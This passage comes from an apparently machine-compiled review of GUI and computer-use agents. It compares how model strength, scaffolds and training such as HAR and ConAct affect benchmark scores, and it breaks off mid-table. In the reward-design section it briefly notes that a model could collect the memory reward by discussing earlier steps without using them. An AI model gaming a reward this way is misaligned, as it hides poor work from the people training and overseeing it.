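All four models could read the screen. GPT-4o answered every question about a screenshot but completed only 4 of the 58 tasks that mostly required clicking something in plain view. Claude completed 33 with the same agent. Its lead may come partly from training on screens, since Anthropic also offered this version of Claude for its own computer-use agent. Davydova and colleagues warn that models are not perfect substitutes within one architecture because they differ in how they respond to prompts, call tools and write valid JSON. These differences could also explain some of Claude's lead.

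### What a prompt cannot supply

Rewriting *c_t* only selects among behaviours that θ already makes possible. If the model assigns a low probability to the right action whatever text comes before it, changing the wording will not help. Four abilities that a GUI agent needs are largely limited by θ in this way.

**Grounding.** GPT-4o's result of 4 tasks out of 58 reflects a lack of grounding, the ability to locate elements on the screen. A model instructed to click precisely still has to find the button. A scaffold can work around this weakness, as AppAgent's did by numbering the elements, but then other software locates them. Grounding is still a problem for current models. Xu and colleagues tested models on recorded phone sessions, where the model has to reproduce each step that a person took. GPT-5.4 chose the right type of action, such as a tap or a scroll, in 88.5% of steps, but got the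 whole action right, including the target, in 70.4%, even with help from a second model trained to locate elements.

Knowledge of interfaces is a partial exception, because people can write facts about an app into the prompt, and AppAgent solved twice as many tasks with such notes as without. But notes cover only the screens that somebody described. The students who tested OSWorld had no notes and had never seen the programs, yet they completed 72.4% of the tasks, presumably because they knew how menus, dialogs and toolbars generally behave. Rawles and colleagues found that their agents missed visual cues, had trouble with sliders and with selecting text, and did not explore, as a person would, when something unexpected happened. Notes about sliders help only if the model can recognise and drag them.

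**Judging one's own success.** Xu and colleagues measured how much it helps to prompt a model to check its own actions. The model proposed three actions for each recorded step and then chose one. The table compares how often that choice was right with how often a single proposal was right, and with the share of steps in which at least one of the three proposals was right.

| Base model | One proposal | Model selects from three | At least one of three right |
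|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.6% | 66.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.4% | 70.9% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.4% | 50.4% | 71.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the right action among its three proposals in most steps but often selected another. Qwen3-VL-8B usually proposed the same action all three times. Xu and colleagues measured the entropy of its choices, which is 0 if a model always proposes the same action and rises as the proposals vary more. The entropy was 0.15 and 0.08 on two sets of phone tasks, compared with 0.34 on a test of ordinary API calls. A model with such low entropy gains little from a second try, and Qwen3-VL-8B tended to keep its original action even when another model's prediction clearly indicated that the action was wrong. This is probably one reason why prompted agents get stuck in loops.

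Reliability depends on how well the base model follows long instructions. A GUI agent's prompt may hold a dozen action definitions, a page of guidelines, notes on the app and a history, and the model has to apply the right line at the right moment. The short instruction that helped Claude Opus in Verma and colleagues' tests also helped Claude Sonnet, but Claude Haiku, the smallest of the three, still did not produce syntactically correct commands for any game. Qwen3.5-9B also scored low with GPT-5.5's skills, which showed that better instructions do not make up for a model that follows them poorly.

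### The arithmetic of errors

Differences between models that look minor on a single step become large over a whole task. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a task takes *n* steps, all of which must be right. The chance of finishing is then

*P* = *pⁿ*

| Right per step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 90% |

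If a single error fails the task, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time fails about 40% of 10-step tasks and more than 90% of 50-step tasks. With a base model that raises per-step accuracy to 99%, it completes about eight times as many of the 50-step tasks.

The formula can also be used to estimate per-step reliability from task success. In Xu and colleagues' test of M3A, GPT-5.4 completed 56.0% of the tasks and took 11.4 steps on average, or about 95% reliability per step. Qwen3-VL-8B completed 40.1% with 13.7 steps, or about 93.5% per step. By this rough estimate, a difference of 1.5 percentage points per step led to a difference of 16 points per task. This also suggests why prompt writers found long tasks so hard to fix. To finish 90% of 50-step tasks, an agent can make only about one fatal mistake per 500 steps.

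The formula makes three assumptions that do not hold on any real screen: every step is equally hard, the outcome of one step does not affect the next, and a single error ruins the task.

Some steps are harder than others, and errors concentrate in the difficult tasks. Suppose an agent never errs in half of its tasks and gets 90% of steps right in the other half. Its average accuracy is still 95% per step, but it finishes 67% of the 10-step tasks and 50% of the 50-step ones, where the formula predicts 60% and 8%. A similar pattern appears in practice. When a GPT-5 agent attempted the same OSWorld tasks ten times each, it solved about a third of them every time and failed about a fifth every time.

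Dependence between steps mostly hurts the agent. Davydova and colleagues describe how one stray click can close a long set-up wizard, so that the agent has to repeat every step. If an agent relies on its own summaries, a wrong summary also misleads it at each later step.

The assumption that matters most is the last one, because an agent that notices an error can often repair it. If it repairs a share *r* of its errors, the effective chance of getting through a step becomes

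*p′* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

With *p* = 95% and *r* = 80%, *p′* is 99%. An agent that errs on 5% of steps but repairs 80% of its errors is therefore as reliable as one that errs on 1% of steps and repairs none, though it takes extra steps to make the repairs.

Recovery also helps explain a gap in Xu and colleagues' results. GPT-5.4 got 70.4% of the recorded steps right, and at that rate it should finish about 2% of 11-step tasks, but it finished 56.0% of tasks on AndroidWorld. The two tests use different tasks, but the main reason is probably that a recorded session has only one accepted answer per step. An agent that opens a menu by another route is marked wrong on the recording, while on a live phone it carries on, and if it opens the wrong page it can press Back. Accuracy on recorded steps should therefore not be used as *p* in the formula.

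*AndroidFlux* measures recovery directly by replaying a recorded attempt at an AndroidWorld task up to the first error, then letting the agent take over. The table compares how many of the same 80 tasks the agent completes from that point and from a clean start.

| Agent | Clean start | From the first error |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, with Gemini 3 Flash | 63 | 54 |
| FinalRun | 53 | 33 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3, 7B model | 47 | 31 |
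| Mobile-Agent-v3, 32B model | 46 | 34 |

All of the agents often recovered from a first error. MobileRun, the best agent from a clean start, also lost the least, failing about one in seven of the tasks it could otherwise do, while FinalRun failed more than a third. These agents differ in their scaffolds as well as their models, so the results cannot be attributed to Gemini alone. *AndroidDaily* similarly reports that general frontier models re-planned or backtracked after a disruption, while models specialised in GUIs tended to carry on regardless or to loop.

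An agent can recover from an error only while it has steps left. AndroidWorld typically allows twice as many steps as a person needs, so on a 10-step task, a detour of more than ten steps means failure even if the agent notices its mistake. A mistaken payment or sent message usually can't be undone, so *r* is close to zero and the chance of getting that step right is about *p*.

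## Does the surrounding program still matter when the model is strong?

A scaffold can help an agent catch its mistakes by returning a fresh screenshot after every click, keeping a list of remaining steps, or blocking a command that keeps failing. It can also make mistakes less likely. AppAgent's scaffold did this by letting GPT-4V pick numbered elements instead of coordinates. But GPT-4V was weak at operating computers, and researchers disagree about how much of this help the models of late 2026 still need.

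### Two views of the scaffold

On one view, a scaffold makes up for weaknesses that better models don't have. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) take a moderate version of this view in *OpenGCUA*. A typical scaffold follows fixed rules, such as sending the model a screenshot after every step. They argue that as models improve, the model should make these decisions and the scaffold should only provide the means to carry them out. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, also expect training to absorb some of the scaffold into the model's weights.

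Another view is that a good scaffold helps however strong the model is. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) want agents "whose long-horizon reliability comes from the harness, not from the model alone". They point out that some information an agent needs never appears on the screen, such as how many steps it has left or whether it has saved its work.

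The views make different predictions. For a model *m*, let *S*(*m*, *h*) be its score with scaffold *h*. The gain from replacing a plain scaffold *h*₀ with a better one *h*₁ is

Δ(*m*) = *S*(*m*, *h*₁) − *S*(*m*, *h*₀)

If scaffolds only compensate for the model's weaknesses, Δ should fall towards zero as models improve. Some decline is unavoidable, because a model that already scores 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 points.

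### Agent S3 around four models

In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) built desktop tasks with six difficulty levels. They had an agent complete a chain of easy subtasks, then merged the first one to six of them into a single request. A level 1 task takes about 5 steps and a level 6 task about 45.

The first tests used almost no scaffold. The model received the task, the screenshot and its own earlier thoughts, and wrote Python code for the next mouse or keyboard action. OpenAI's o4-mini completed 18% of the tasks at level 1 and 4% at level 6, and GPT-4.1 completed none beyond level 3. People completed 70% of the level 6 tasks.

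Success on level 1 roughly doubled for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 when they ran inside Agent S3, a scaffold that adds explicit planning and has the model check its intermediate steps. Agent S2.5, an earlier version with a simpler self-check, helped about as much, so the more elaborate checking seems to have added little.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that two models completed inside Agent S3.

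| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 18 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 62 | 32 | 20 | 22 | 16 | 14 |

Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.1 added 26 points at level 1, somewhat more than the scaffold had added for GPT-4.1. At level 6 it added 4 points, or two tasks out of 50. Another model judged the results, and it accepted 12% of deliberately constructed near-misses, so its errors could partly explain scores this low.

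This experiment shows that a scaffold can help weak models on easy tasks. It does not show whether the help shrinks as models get stronger, because Xie, Xu and colleagues describe Agent S3's gain only for the two weaker models. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, they say only that the combination with Agent S3 reached the highest scores.

### Eight models, with and without a shell

Zhou and colleagues come closer to measuring Δ. They ran eight models from 2026 on 82 tasks from OSWorld-v2, a successor to OSWorld with longer tasks. In the plain scaffold, the model could use only the mouse and keyboard, but could issue several actions at once. In the full OpenGCUA scaffold, it wrote Python programs that mixed clicks with shell commands, and it decided when to request a screenshot. Scores are out of 100 with partial credit, and the last column gives the share of tasks completed in full.

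| Model | Plain | Full | Gain | Share of missing points gained | Tasks completed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1 | 75.7 | 8.7 | 26% | 36.6% → 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7 | 70.1 | 9.4 | 24% | 29.3% → 36.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.1 | 67.0 | 16.9 | 34% | 22.0% → 31.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 | 64.0 | 17.1 | 32% | 17.1% → 28.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.7 | 59.2 | 18.5 | 31% | 15.9% → 22.0% |
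| Qwen3.8-Flash | 38.9 | 60.5 | 21.6 | 35% | 14.2% → 27.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 | 64.9 | 35.2 | 50% | 14.6% → 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 57.7 | 29.8 | 41% | 8.5% → 26.8% |

The gain from the full scaffold shrinks almost consistently as models get stronger. The strongest models also gained a smaller share of the points they were missing, so having less room to improve does not fully explain the decline. Still, every model's gain was well above zero, and GPT-6 Astra completed about eight more tasks out of 82 with the full scaffold. The pattern is much weaker when measured by full completions, where Kimi K3 gained 6.1 points, less than GPT-6 Astra's 9.7.

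The comparison exaggerates the trend somewhat. A model may score low with the plain scaffold because it is weak, unlucky or poorly suited to the action format, and a low starting score tends to produce a large gain. GLM-5.3-Flash rose from seventh place to fourth when the scaffold changed, which suggests that being limited to mouse and keyboard actions had hidden much of its ability.

Zhou and colleagues also tested intermediate scaffolds for some of the models. The second column adds shell commands to the batches of clicks. In the third, the model writes both as one program. The last also gives the model control over screenshots and a to-do list, and adds rules for trimming old material from the context.

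| | Clicks in batches | Clicks and shell in batches | Clicks and shell as code | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7 | 65.7 | – | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 | 57.2 | 62.4 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 | 55.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 50.9 | 56.7 | 57.7 |

Shell access explains most of the trend. It added 23 to 26 points to the scores of the two weakest models but only 5 to Claude Opus 5's. Being able to edit a file with a command helps a model that clicks badly much more than one that clicks well, which can often get the same result through the menus.

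Writing the actions as code added 6.1 points on average for the three models tested and cut the number of steps by 14.8%. In a batch, the model has to choose every action before it sees the result of the first, whereas a program can check a result before choosing the next action. In one task, GPT-6 Astra's program copied an email draft from the screen, compared it with a saved version and clicked Send only if the two matched. In another, a loop opened seven sections of a website and checked after each click that the right one was showing, without another call to the model. The last two changes together gave Claude Opus 5 another 4.4 points, compared with 6.8 to 9.1 for the other three models, so this part of the gain shrinks much more slowly than the benefit of the shell as models get stronger.

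Letting the model make more of the decisions, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, had little effect on scores. Qwen3.8-Max scored 1.9 points higher and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 1.4 points higher when they could choose when to see a screenshot. Both took more steps but could reuse more of their earlier input at a discount (86.1% instead of 75.6% for Qwen3.8-Max). Having the models state the purpose of each program lowered both scores slightly. Neither model is among the strongest, so the experiment does not test the claim that a better model makes better use of this freedom.

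The full scaffold cut steps by 53% on average and reduced Claude Opus 5's output from 378,300 tokens per task to 89,300. With the scaffold, Qwen3.8-Flash scored 60.5, almost the same as Claude Opus 5 with clicks alone, at about $0.38 per task. GPT-6 Astra scored 15 points higher than Qwen3.8-Flash but cost about $15.26 per task, forty times as much.

### Ten points for Claude Opus 5

Yu and colleagues at Huawei kept the model, Claude Opus 5, fixed and changed the program around it. Their agent, built on the openJiuwen framework, scored 93.5% on the 361 tasks of OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. Anthropic's own agent scored 83.4% with the same model.

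The scaffold has three groups of mechanisms:

- **Memory and state.** The context keeps only the last three screenshots. The scaffold counts actions, warns the model after six edits without a save, advises a change of approach when a call fails the same way three times, and refuses the call after the sixth failure.
- **Checks before acting.** A separate pass that is instructed to change nothing inspects the files and programs named in the request, loads notes about the relevant applications and decides whether the task is possible.
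- **Checks after acting.** Every input reports whether it reached the intended window, and returns a new picture of that window.

A ten-point gain for one of the strongest models of 2026 is evidence against the idea that scaffolds help only weak models. The same model gained a similar 9.4 points in *OpenGCUA*, although the benchmarks and the plain scaffolds differ.

Some of the ten-point gain may have other causes. Yu and colleagues took Anthropic's score from the public leaderboard instead of rerunning the test. Both agents had a budget of 100 steps, but the openJiuwen agent followed the leaderboard's rule for "agentic frameworks", which counts only mouse and keyboard actions. Anthropic's entry is in the "general model" category, so its steps may have been counted more strictly. The openJiuwen prompt also contains about two dozen rules, most of which the team wrote after seeing the agent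 fail. If those failures happened on this benchmark, part of the gain comes from fitting the prompt to its tasks.

To find out what each group contributes, the team removed one at a time and reran part of the benchmark.

| Removed | Tasks rerun | Score with everything | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| State signals, keeping one screenshot | 93 across several applications | 83.2 | 77.1 |
| State signals, keeping all screenshots | the same 93 | 83.2 | 78.1 |
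| Checks before acting | 50 in the operating system and GIMP | 50 | 47 |
| Checks after acting | 49 in Writer and GIMP | 49 | 47 |

The first two rows show the effect most clearly. When only one screenshot was kept, the model could no longer see the window it was copying from. When all were kept, up to 112 images filled the context, most of them out of date. But these runs also lacked the counters and warnings, so we cannot tell how much each part contributed.

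The checks before acting were meant to catch impossible requests, but the agent recognised all 14 without them. They helped instead on two tasks that the agent failed without them because it lacked a convention written in the notes. In one, "the current directory" meant the directory of the open terminal, but the agent ran its command from the home directory. A stronger model might guess this convention more often, but it partly depends on how the phrase is used in the benchmark.

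The checks after acting lowered cost, but neither of the two lost tasks resulted from a missing check. Without automatic screenshots, the agent asked to see the screen 195 times on the 26 GIMP tasks, up from 61, and its estimated cost rose from $30.85 to $48.40. Yu and colleagues tested only one model, in single runs, so they cannot say whether a weaker model would gain more.

### Who should decide when to look?

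The two teams reached opposite conclusions about when to send screenshots. *OpenGCUA* saved money by letting the model decide when to request a screenshot, which kept unnecessary images out of the context. In the openJiuwen agent, sending one automatically after every click was cheaper because the model didn't have to make a separate request.

The likely reason is that the agents work differently. An agent that writes long programs often changes a file and reads the result as text, so a screenshot would add nothing new, whereas an agent that makes one click at a time almost always needs to see what the click did. If so, the right rule depends on the action space, and copying the screenshot rule from one of these scaffolds into the other could make the second scaffold worse.

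### A to-do list that helps one model and hinders another

An addition that helps a weaker model can also hurt a strong one. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios*, built a benchmark of 300 phone tasks, with seven apps adapted from open-source projects, and changed one part of the scaffold at a time. The agent sees only screenshots and can take up to 150 steps.

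The plain scaffold keeps the model's past reasoning and the last two screenshots. With it, Qwen3.7-Plus completed 49.3% of tasks. Removing the past reasoning lowered that to 41.7%, while keeping eight screenshots instead of two raised it to 52.0%. Keeping sixteen brought no further gain.

They then added a state tracker, in which the model records the task's requirements, what it has done and what remains. In the structured version it fills in predefined fields, and in the free-form version it writes without a set format. The table gives the share of tasks completed, with the average share of subtasks completed in brackets.

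| | No tracker | Free-form tracker | Structured tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 49.3% (63.8) | 50.3% (64.7) | 54.3% (68.4) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% (75.9) | 65.7% (75.8) | 64.0% (74.0) |

The structured tracker helped Qwen3.7-Plus on both measures. GPT-5.6 Sol completed four more tasks with it but fewer subtasks overall. On the 78 tasks that span several apps, GPT-5.6 Sol's average fell from 64.2 to 54.0, while Qwen3.7-Plus gained 1.6 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra structure can guide one model and constrain another. GPT-5.6 Sol may already track its progress in its own reasoning, so the tracker would add work and could introduce errors. This explanation is a guess, because the comparison covers only two models and apparently one run of each version.

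Additions can also make each other redundant. With one screenshot in the context, the structured tracker raised Qwen3.7-Plus's completion rate from 43.3% to 53.7%. With eight, it left the average score almost unchanged (67.1 without the tracker, 67.0 with it). The tracker and the old screenshots both give the model a record of what it has already seen, so each reduces the need for the other. On the 20 hardest tasks, however, the tracker still added 14 points with sixteen screenshots in the context.

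### Coding and web benchmarks

Coding agents have a longer record, because many teams have submitted results with the same models. Guo and colleagues collected these results for SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair 500 reported faults in real software, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they complete tasks on a command line. The table shows each model's lowest and highest scores across scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Model | Lowest | Highest | Spread |
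|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% | 53.6% | 4.6 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5 | 33.9% | 49.6% | 15.7 |
| | GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.7% | 78.4% | 13.7 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 76.4% | 18.4 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 80.2% | 20.8 |

(The row for Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaves out an entry of 33.6% from June 2024, before Anthropic updated the model that October.)

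On SWE-bench, the scaffold matters less for newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python, and 77.6% in OpenHands, a much larger system. On Terminal-Bench, the gap between scaffolds has not shrunk. The benchmarks may differ because a SWE-bench agent only has to deliver a correct patch, while a Terminal-Bench agent has to manage a live machine and depends heavily on the scaffold to wait for commands, read long output and know when to stop. A GUI agent's work is more like that of a Terminal-Bench agent.

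These are leaderboard results, and Guo and colleagues warn that submissions also differ in prompts, settings and budgets. Even so, the model usually affects the score more than the scaffold does. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, the Terminal-Bench score rose 32.6 points, from 49.6% with GPT-5 to 82.2% with GPT-5.5, while the median spread across scaffolds running the same model was 13.6 points.

The same applies to websites. On WebArena, GPT-4o completed 13.1% of tasks with almost no scaffold and 54.6% with the best one, while Gemini 3 Pro completed between 51.2% and 71.6%, depending on the scaffold. Gemini 3 Pro's range is half as wide, but the two ranges are not directly comparable because Gemini 3 Pro's lowest score already includes a working browser scaffold.

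A model can also succeed in every scaffold but cost far more to run in some than in others. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had agents perform the same six operations on a software repository, such as creating a branch and opening a pull request. They tested seven scaffolds and five models, though not every combination. Two minimal scaffolds completed every run and cost between a fifth and a twenty-eighth as much as the other five. A small 27-billion-parameter model completed the task in all the scaffolds, but its cost varied by a factor of 139. The study covers only one short task without a GUI, but it shows that a success rate can fail to reflect most of a scaffold's effects and that a larger scaffold is not always better.

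### When the best scaffold depends on the model

Which scaffold works better can depend on the model. The clearest example is in *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, where replacing a single gesture function with a separate function for each gesture had opposite effects on Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash Next.

A standard way to describe this splits a score into four parts:

*S*(*m*, *h*) = *μ* + *α_m* + *β_h* + *γ_mh*

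Here *μ* is the overall average, *α_m* is what the model adds with any scaffold, *β_h* is what the scaffold adds with any model, and *γ_mh* is the effect specific to that pair. Kimi K3 scores 32.7 with the single function and 87.7 with the other scaffold, while Qwen3.8 Flash Next scores 81.6 and 28.9. The average of the four scores is 57.7. The model effect is 2.5 points in either direction, the scaffold effect is 0.5, and the pair effect is 27. The pair effect still averages about 18 points over the 18 matched settings that Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested.

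Nearly all of the variation in these four scores therefore lies in the fit between model and scaffold.

The studies suggest several reasons why a scaffold that suits one model can hurt another. It can conflict with conventions the other model learned in training, such as its coordinate scale. It can also duplicate something the model already does, as the state tracker perhaps did for GPT-5.6 Sol. And builders usually improve a scaffold by watching one model fail and adding a rule to prevent the mistake, which another model then has to read and follow even if it would never make that mistake.

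Some of this mismatch is easy to repair. With error messages from the scaffold, Qwen3.8 Flash Next corrected 98.7% of its badly formatted replies within three attempts. But 38% of the runs with such a correction still scored zero, so the wrong format was often not the only problem.

### A score for the pair

The 126 scaffolds that Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested combine three sets of functions, three reply formats, seven ways of presenting the history and two screenshot sizes. To summarise how eight models did with all of them on the same 55 tasks, the researchers propose a Harness Index, which for one model on one task is

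HI = 100 − √((100 − *μ*)² + *σ*²)

where *μ* is the mean score across the scaffolds and *σ* the standard deviation. They average this over the tasks. The index punishes inconsistency. If a model scores 80 with every scaffold, its index is 80. If it scores 100 with half of them and 60 with the other half, its mean is still 80 but its index is about 72.

| Model | Mean | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Harness Index |
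|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.3 | 58.0 | 94.4 | 73.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 75.6 | 14.3 | 94.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 72.9 | 9.1 | 92.4 | 52.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 68.0 | 10.9 | 90.7 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.9 | 24.4 | 88.9 | 43.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.3 | 3.8 | 95.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 24.6 | 1.8 | 81.6 | 14.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 56.0 | 12.3 |

The first six models' scores span 7 points (89 to 96) when each uses its best scaffold, but their mean scores across scaffolds span 30. Much of the difference between these models therefore disappears when each has the scaffold that suits it. The best scores somewhat overstate every model's ability, since the highest of 126 results, most from single runs, partly reflects luck. The 55 tasks may also be too easy to separate strong models once the interface works.

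GPT-6 Astra is the exception that best supports the first view, scoring 58 even with its worst scaffold. But Claude Fable 5, the second-best model on average, dropped to 14.3 with its worst, so a strong model's score can still depend on its scaffold.

Every model did worse when the scaffold replaced the full record of earlier steps with short descriptions and kept only the current screenshot. Even GPT-6 Astra lost 11.5 points, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 24.5. A model with frozen weights has no other record of its earlier steps, and the scaffold determines what that record contains.

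Replacing the model in a working agent may make the agent worse, even if the new model ranks higher on a leaderboard. The leaderboard tested the new model in its own scaffold, but the agent's builder tuned the agent's scaffold for the old model. Performance may suffer until somebody changes the action format, removes rules written for the old model and tests the agent again.

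## Did training models on screens remove the dependence?

A builder who can train the model can also repair a mismatch between model and scaffold by changing the weights θ instead of the scaffold. From about 2024, many researchers did this by training small open models on screenshots paired with the correct actions. Researchers call such a model a native GUI agent.

Wang and colleagues give the usual reasons for moving from prompting to training: prompts were fragile, hand-written knowledge did not carry over to new apps, and outsiders could not adapt closed-weight models to screens.

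General models were also bad at locating elements on a screen. ScreenSpot-V2 tests whether a model can find a described element in a screenshot. GPT-4o scored 79.1% on it with the help of OS-Atlas-4B, a small model trained to locate elements. UI-TARS-2B, a native agent with two billion parameters, scored 84.7% by itself.

### Copying actions, then earning rewards

*A Survey on GUI Agents with Foundation Models Enhanced by Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Huang, 2025) sorts GUI agents into those built by prompting, by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning.

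In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer has a collection of contexts *c*, each with a known correct action *a\**, and adjusts θ to reduce

*L*(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(*a\** | *c*)

The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the correct action, so the model learns to imitate the collection. SeeClick, which Cheng and colleagues released in 2024, is an early example. Its training concentrated on grounding, which means finding where to click for a given description. SeeClick has 9.8 billion parameters, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a newer general model a third of its size, later overtook it because it was a better starting model. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on AITW, a collection of recorded phone sessions, SeeClick got 59.3% of steps right, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 65.4% after fine-tuning on the same data.

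A model learns little about its own mistakes from imitation, because the collection contains only correct actions. UI-TARS, which Qin and colleagues released in 2025, learned from interaction traces collected across hundreds of virtual machines, according to *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*. One version used direct preference optimisation, a simpler method related to reinforcement learning. The trainer gives the model a better and a worse response to the same situation and adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the better one more probable. UI-TARS also writes out its reasoning before each action, as a ReAct agent does, but it learned to do this in training rather than from worked examples in the prompt.

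### Reflexion's note as a training exercise

Wang and colleagues noticed that native agents tended to reason about each screen as if it were the first. In one example, the user wants to find a gym in a navigation app and then book a ride there with Uber. The agent has already entered the gym as the destination. An ordinary native agent starts again from the goal, decides it must locate a gym, and scrolls down. Their agent, HAR-GUI-3B, writes that it has already entered the gym and taps "Choose UberX".

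HAR stands for history-aware reasoning. The starting model was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and a model 24 times its size, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, served as its teacher. Training had three stages:

1. **Warm-up.** Supervised fine-tuning on 4,000 exercises in understanding screens, 20,000 in locating elements, 58,000 steps for which the teacher had written out the reasoning, and 100,000 short summaries of what an action achieved.
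2. **Correction.** The warmed-up model attempted recorded tasks, and the researchers collected its errors. For each error the teacher wrote up to three guidelines. The model then received its wrong answer with the guidelines, wrote a reflection, and tried again for a reward.
3. **Practice without help.** The model tried such steps again with no guidelines in the prompt, mixed with 15,000 grounding exercises.

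The second stage closely resembles Reflexion, with two differences. HAR's teacher knows the correct action when it writes the note, so it is less likely to make a doubtful diagnosis like the one in the mug game. The agent also no longer has the note when it works for a user, because the note's effect is supposed to be in θ.

The reward for a response is

*r* = *r*_format × (*r*_action + 0.2 × *r*_memory)

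The format term is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise, so a badly formatted answer gets no reward. The memory term is 1 if another large model judges that the reasoning takes earlier steps into account. For most actions *r*_action is 1 or 0, but for a click it depends on the distance from the target. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide, a click 10 pixels off scores 1.75 and one 150 pixels to one side scores 0.25.

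The model writes several responses to each exercise, and the trainer compares each reward with the group:

*E_i* = (*r_i* − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive *E* more probable and the others less so. A model can earn the memory term by discussing its earlier steps without making good use of them, although at 0.2 the incentive is small.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could achieve the same result. They trained one version with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with an added instruction to attend to its history. The instruction lowered accuracy on AITW from 56.7% to 54.4%, while the full HAR recipe reached 61.6%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on whole tasks also lowered the model's grounding score on ScreenSpot from 81.9% to 69.5%, so the third stage mixes in grounding exercises.

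The gain from HAR looks smaller when compared with plain fine-tuning. The starting model got 35.8% of AITW steps right. Fine-tuning it on AITW alone raised that to 65.4%, and HAR followed by the same fine-tuning raised it to 70.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the same kind of data as the test.

The 415 tasks in mini-programs inside Alipay, a Chinese payment app, are a better test of what HAR adds. None of the models had trained on these tasks, and the only action was a click. The table gives the percentage of whole tasks that each model got right.

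| | Takeaway food | Restaurants | Finance | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (the starting model) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 8.2 |
| InfiGUI-R1-3B | 0.0 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| UI-R1-3B | 1.0 | 4.8 | 19.8 | 9.9 |
| GUI-R1-3B | 10.7 | 5.8 | 30.0 | 14.8 |
| HAR-GUI-3B | 24.3 | 11.8 | 35.6 | 21.8 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (the teacher) | 17.7 | 20.6 | 57.4 | 21.8 |
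| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 10.2 |

The first five models share an architecture, so the large differences between them come mostly from training. Training could also hurt, as InfiGUI-R1 did worse than the starting model in finance. HAR-GUI-3B beat its teacher on takeaway food and tied with it on insurance, but fell well behind in the other two categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have done poorly partly because of the set-up, since Gemini models give positions on their own scale. Even the best result in the table leaves more than 40% of tasks unfinished.

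### Teaching a model to keep its own notes

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemGUI-Agent*, attribute the failure of phone agents on long tasks to ReAct's format. A ReAct-style agent adds a record of every step to its prompt, and a price or phone number seen twenty steps ago gets lost among the records or survives only as a paraphrase. They point to GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a native agent that completes 71.6% of tasks on AndroidWorld (about 8 steps on average), 38.2% on MobileWorld (about 28) and 11.7% on MemGUI-Bench (about 36). But the benchmarks differ in more than length, and most MemGUI-Bench tasks specifically require the agent to remember something.

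Their remedy, ConAct, makes managing the context part of the agent's job. ReAct had enlarged the action space with thoughts, which the scaffold could only append. ConAct adds operations that rewrite the context:

𝒜 = 𝒜_ui ∪ {add, update, delete}

Here 𝒜_ui contains the taps, swipes and other screen actions, and the three new operations edit a list of saved facts. At every step the model also describes the current screen and what it intends to do, then chooses a stretch of its history and replaces it with a summary. Suppose the agent has to compare two laptops in a shopping app and write the cheaper one in a notes app. It saves the first price exactly, replaces the six steps of searching with "found laptop A, price saved", and goes on to the second laptop. When it opens the notes app, both prices are still in the context.

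By step 150 the prompt is only about 1,500 tokens shorter, roughly the length of one screenshot. The benefit probably comes more from keeping exact facts than from shortening the prompt.

Liu and colleagues first tried ConAct as a prompt, with no training, on Qwen3-VL models of several sizes. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed on the first attempt.

| Base model | ReAct-style prompt | ConAct prompt |
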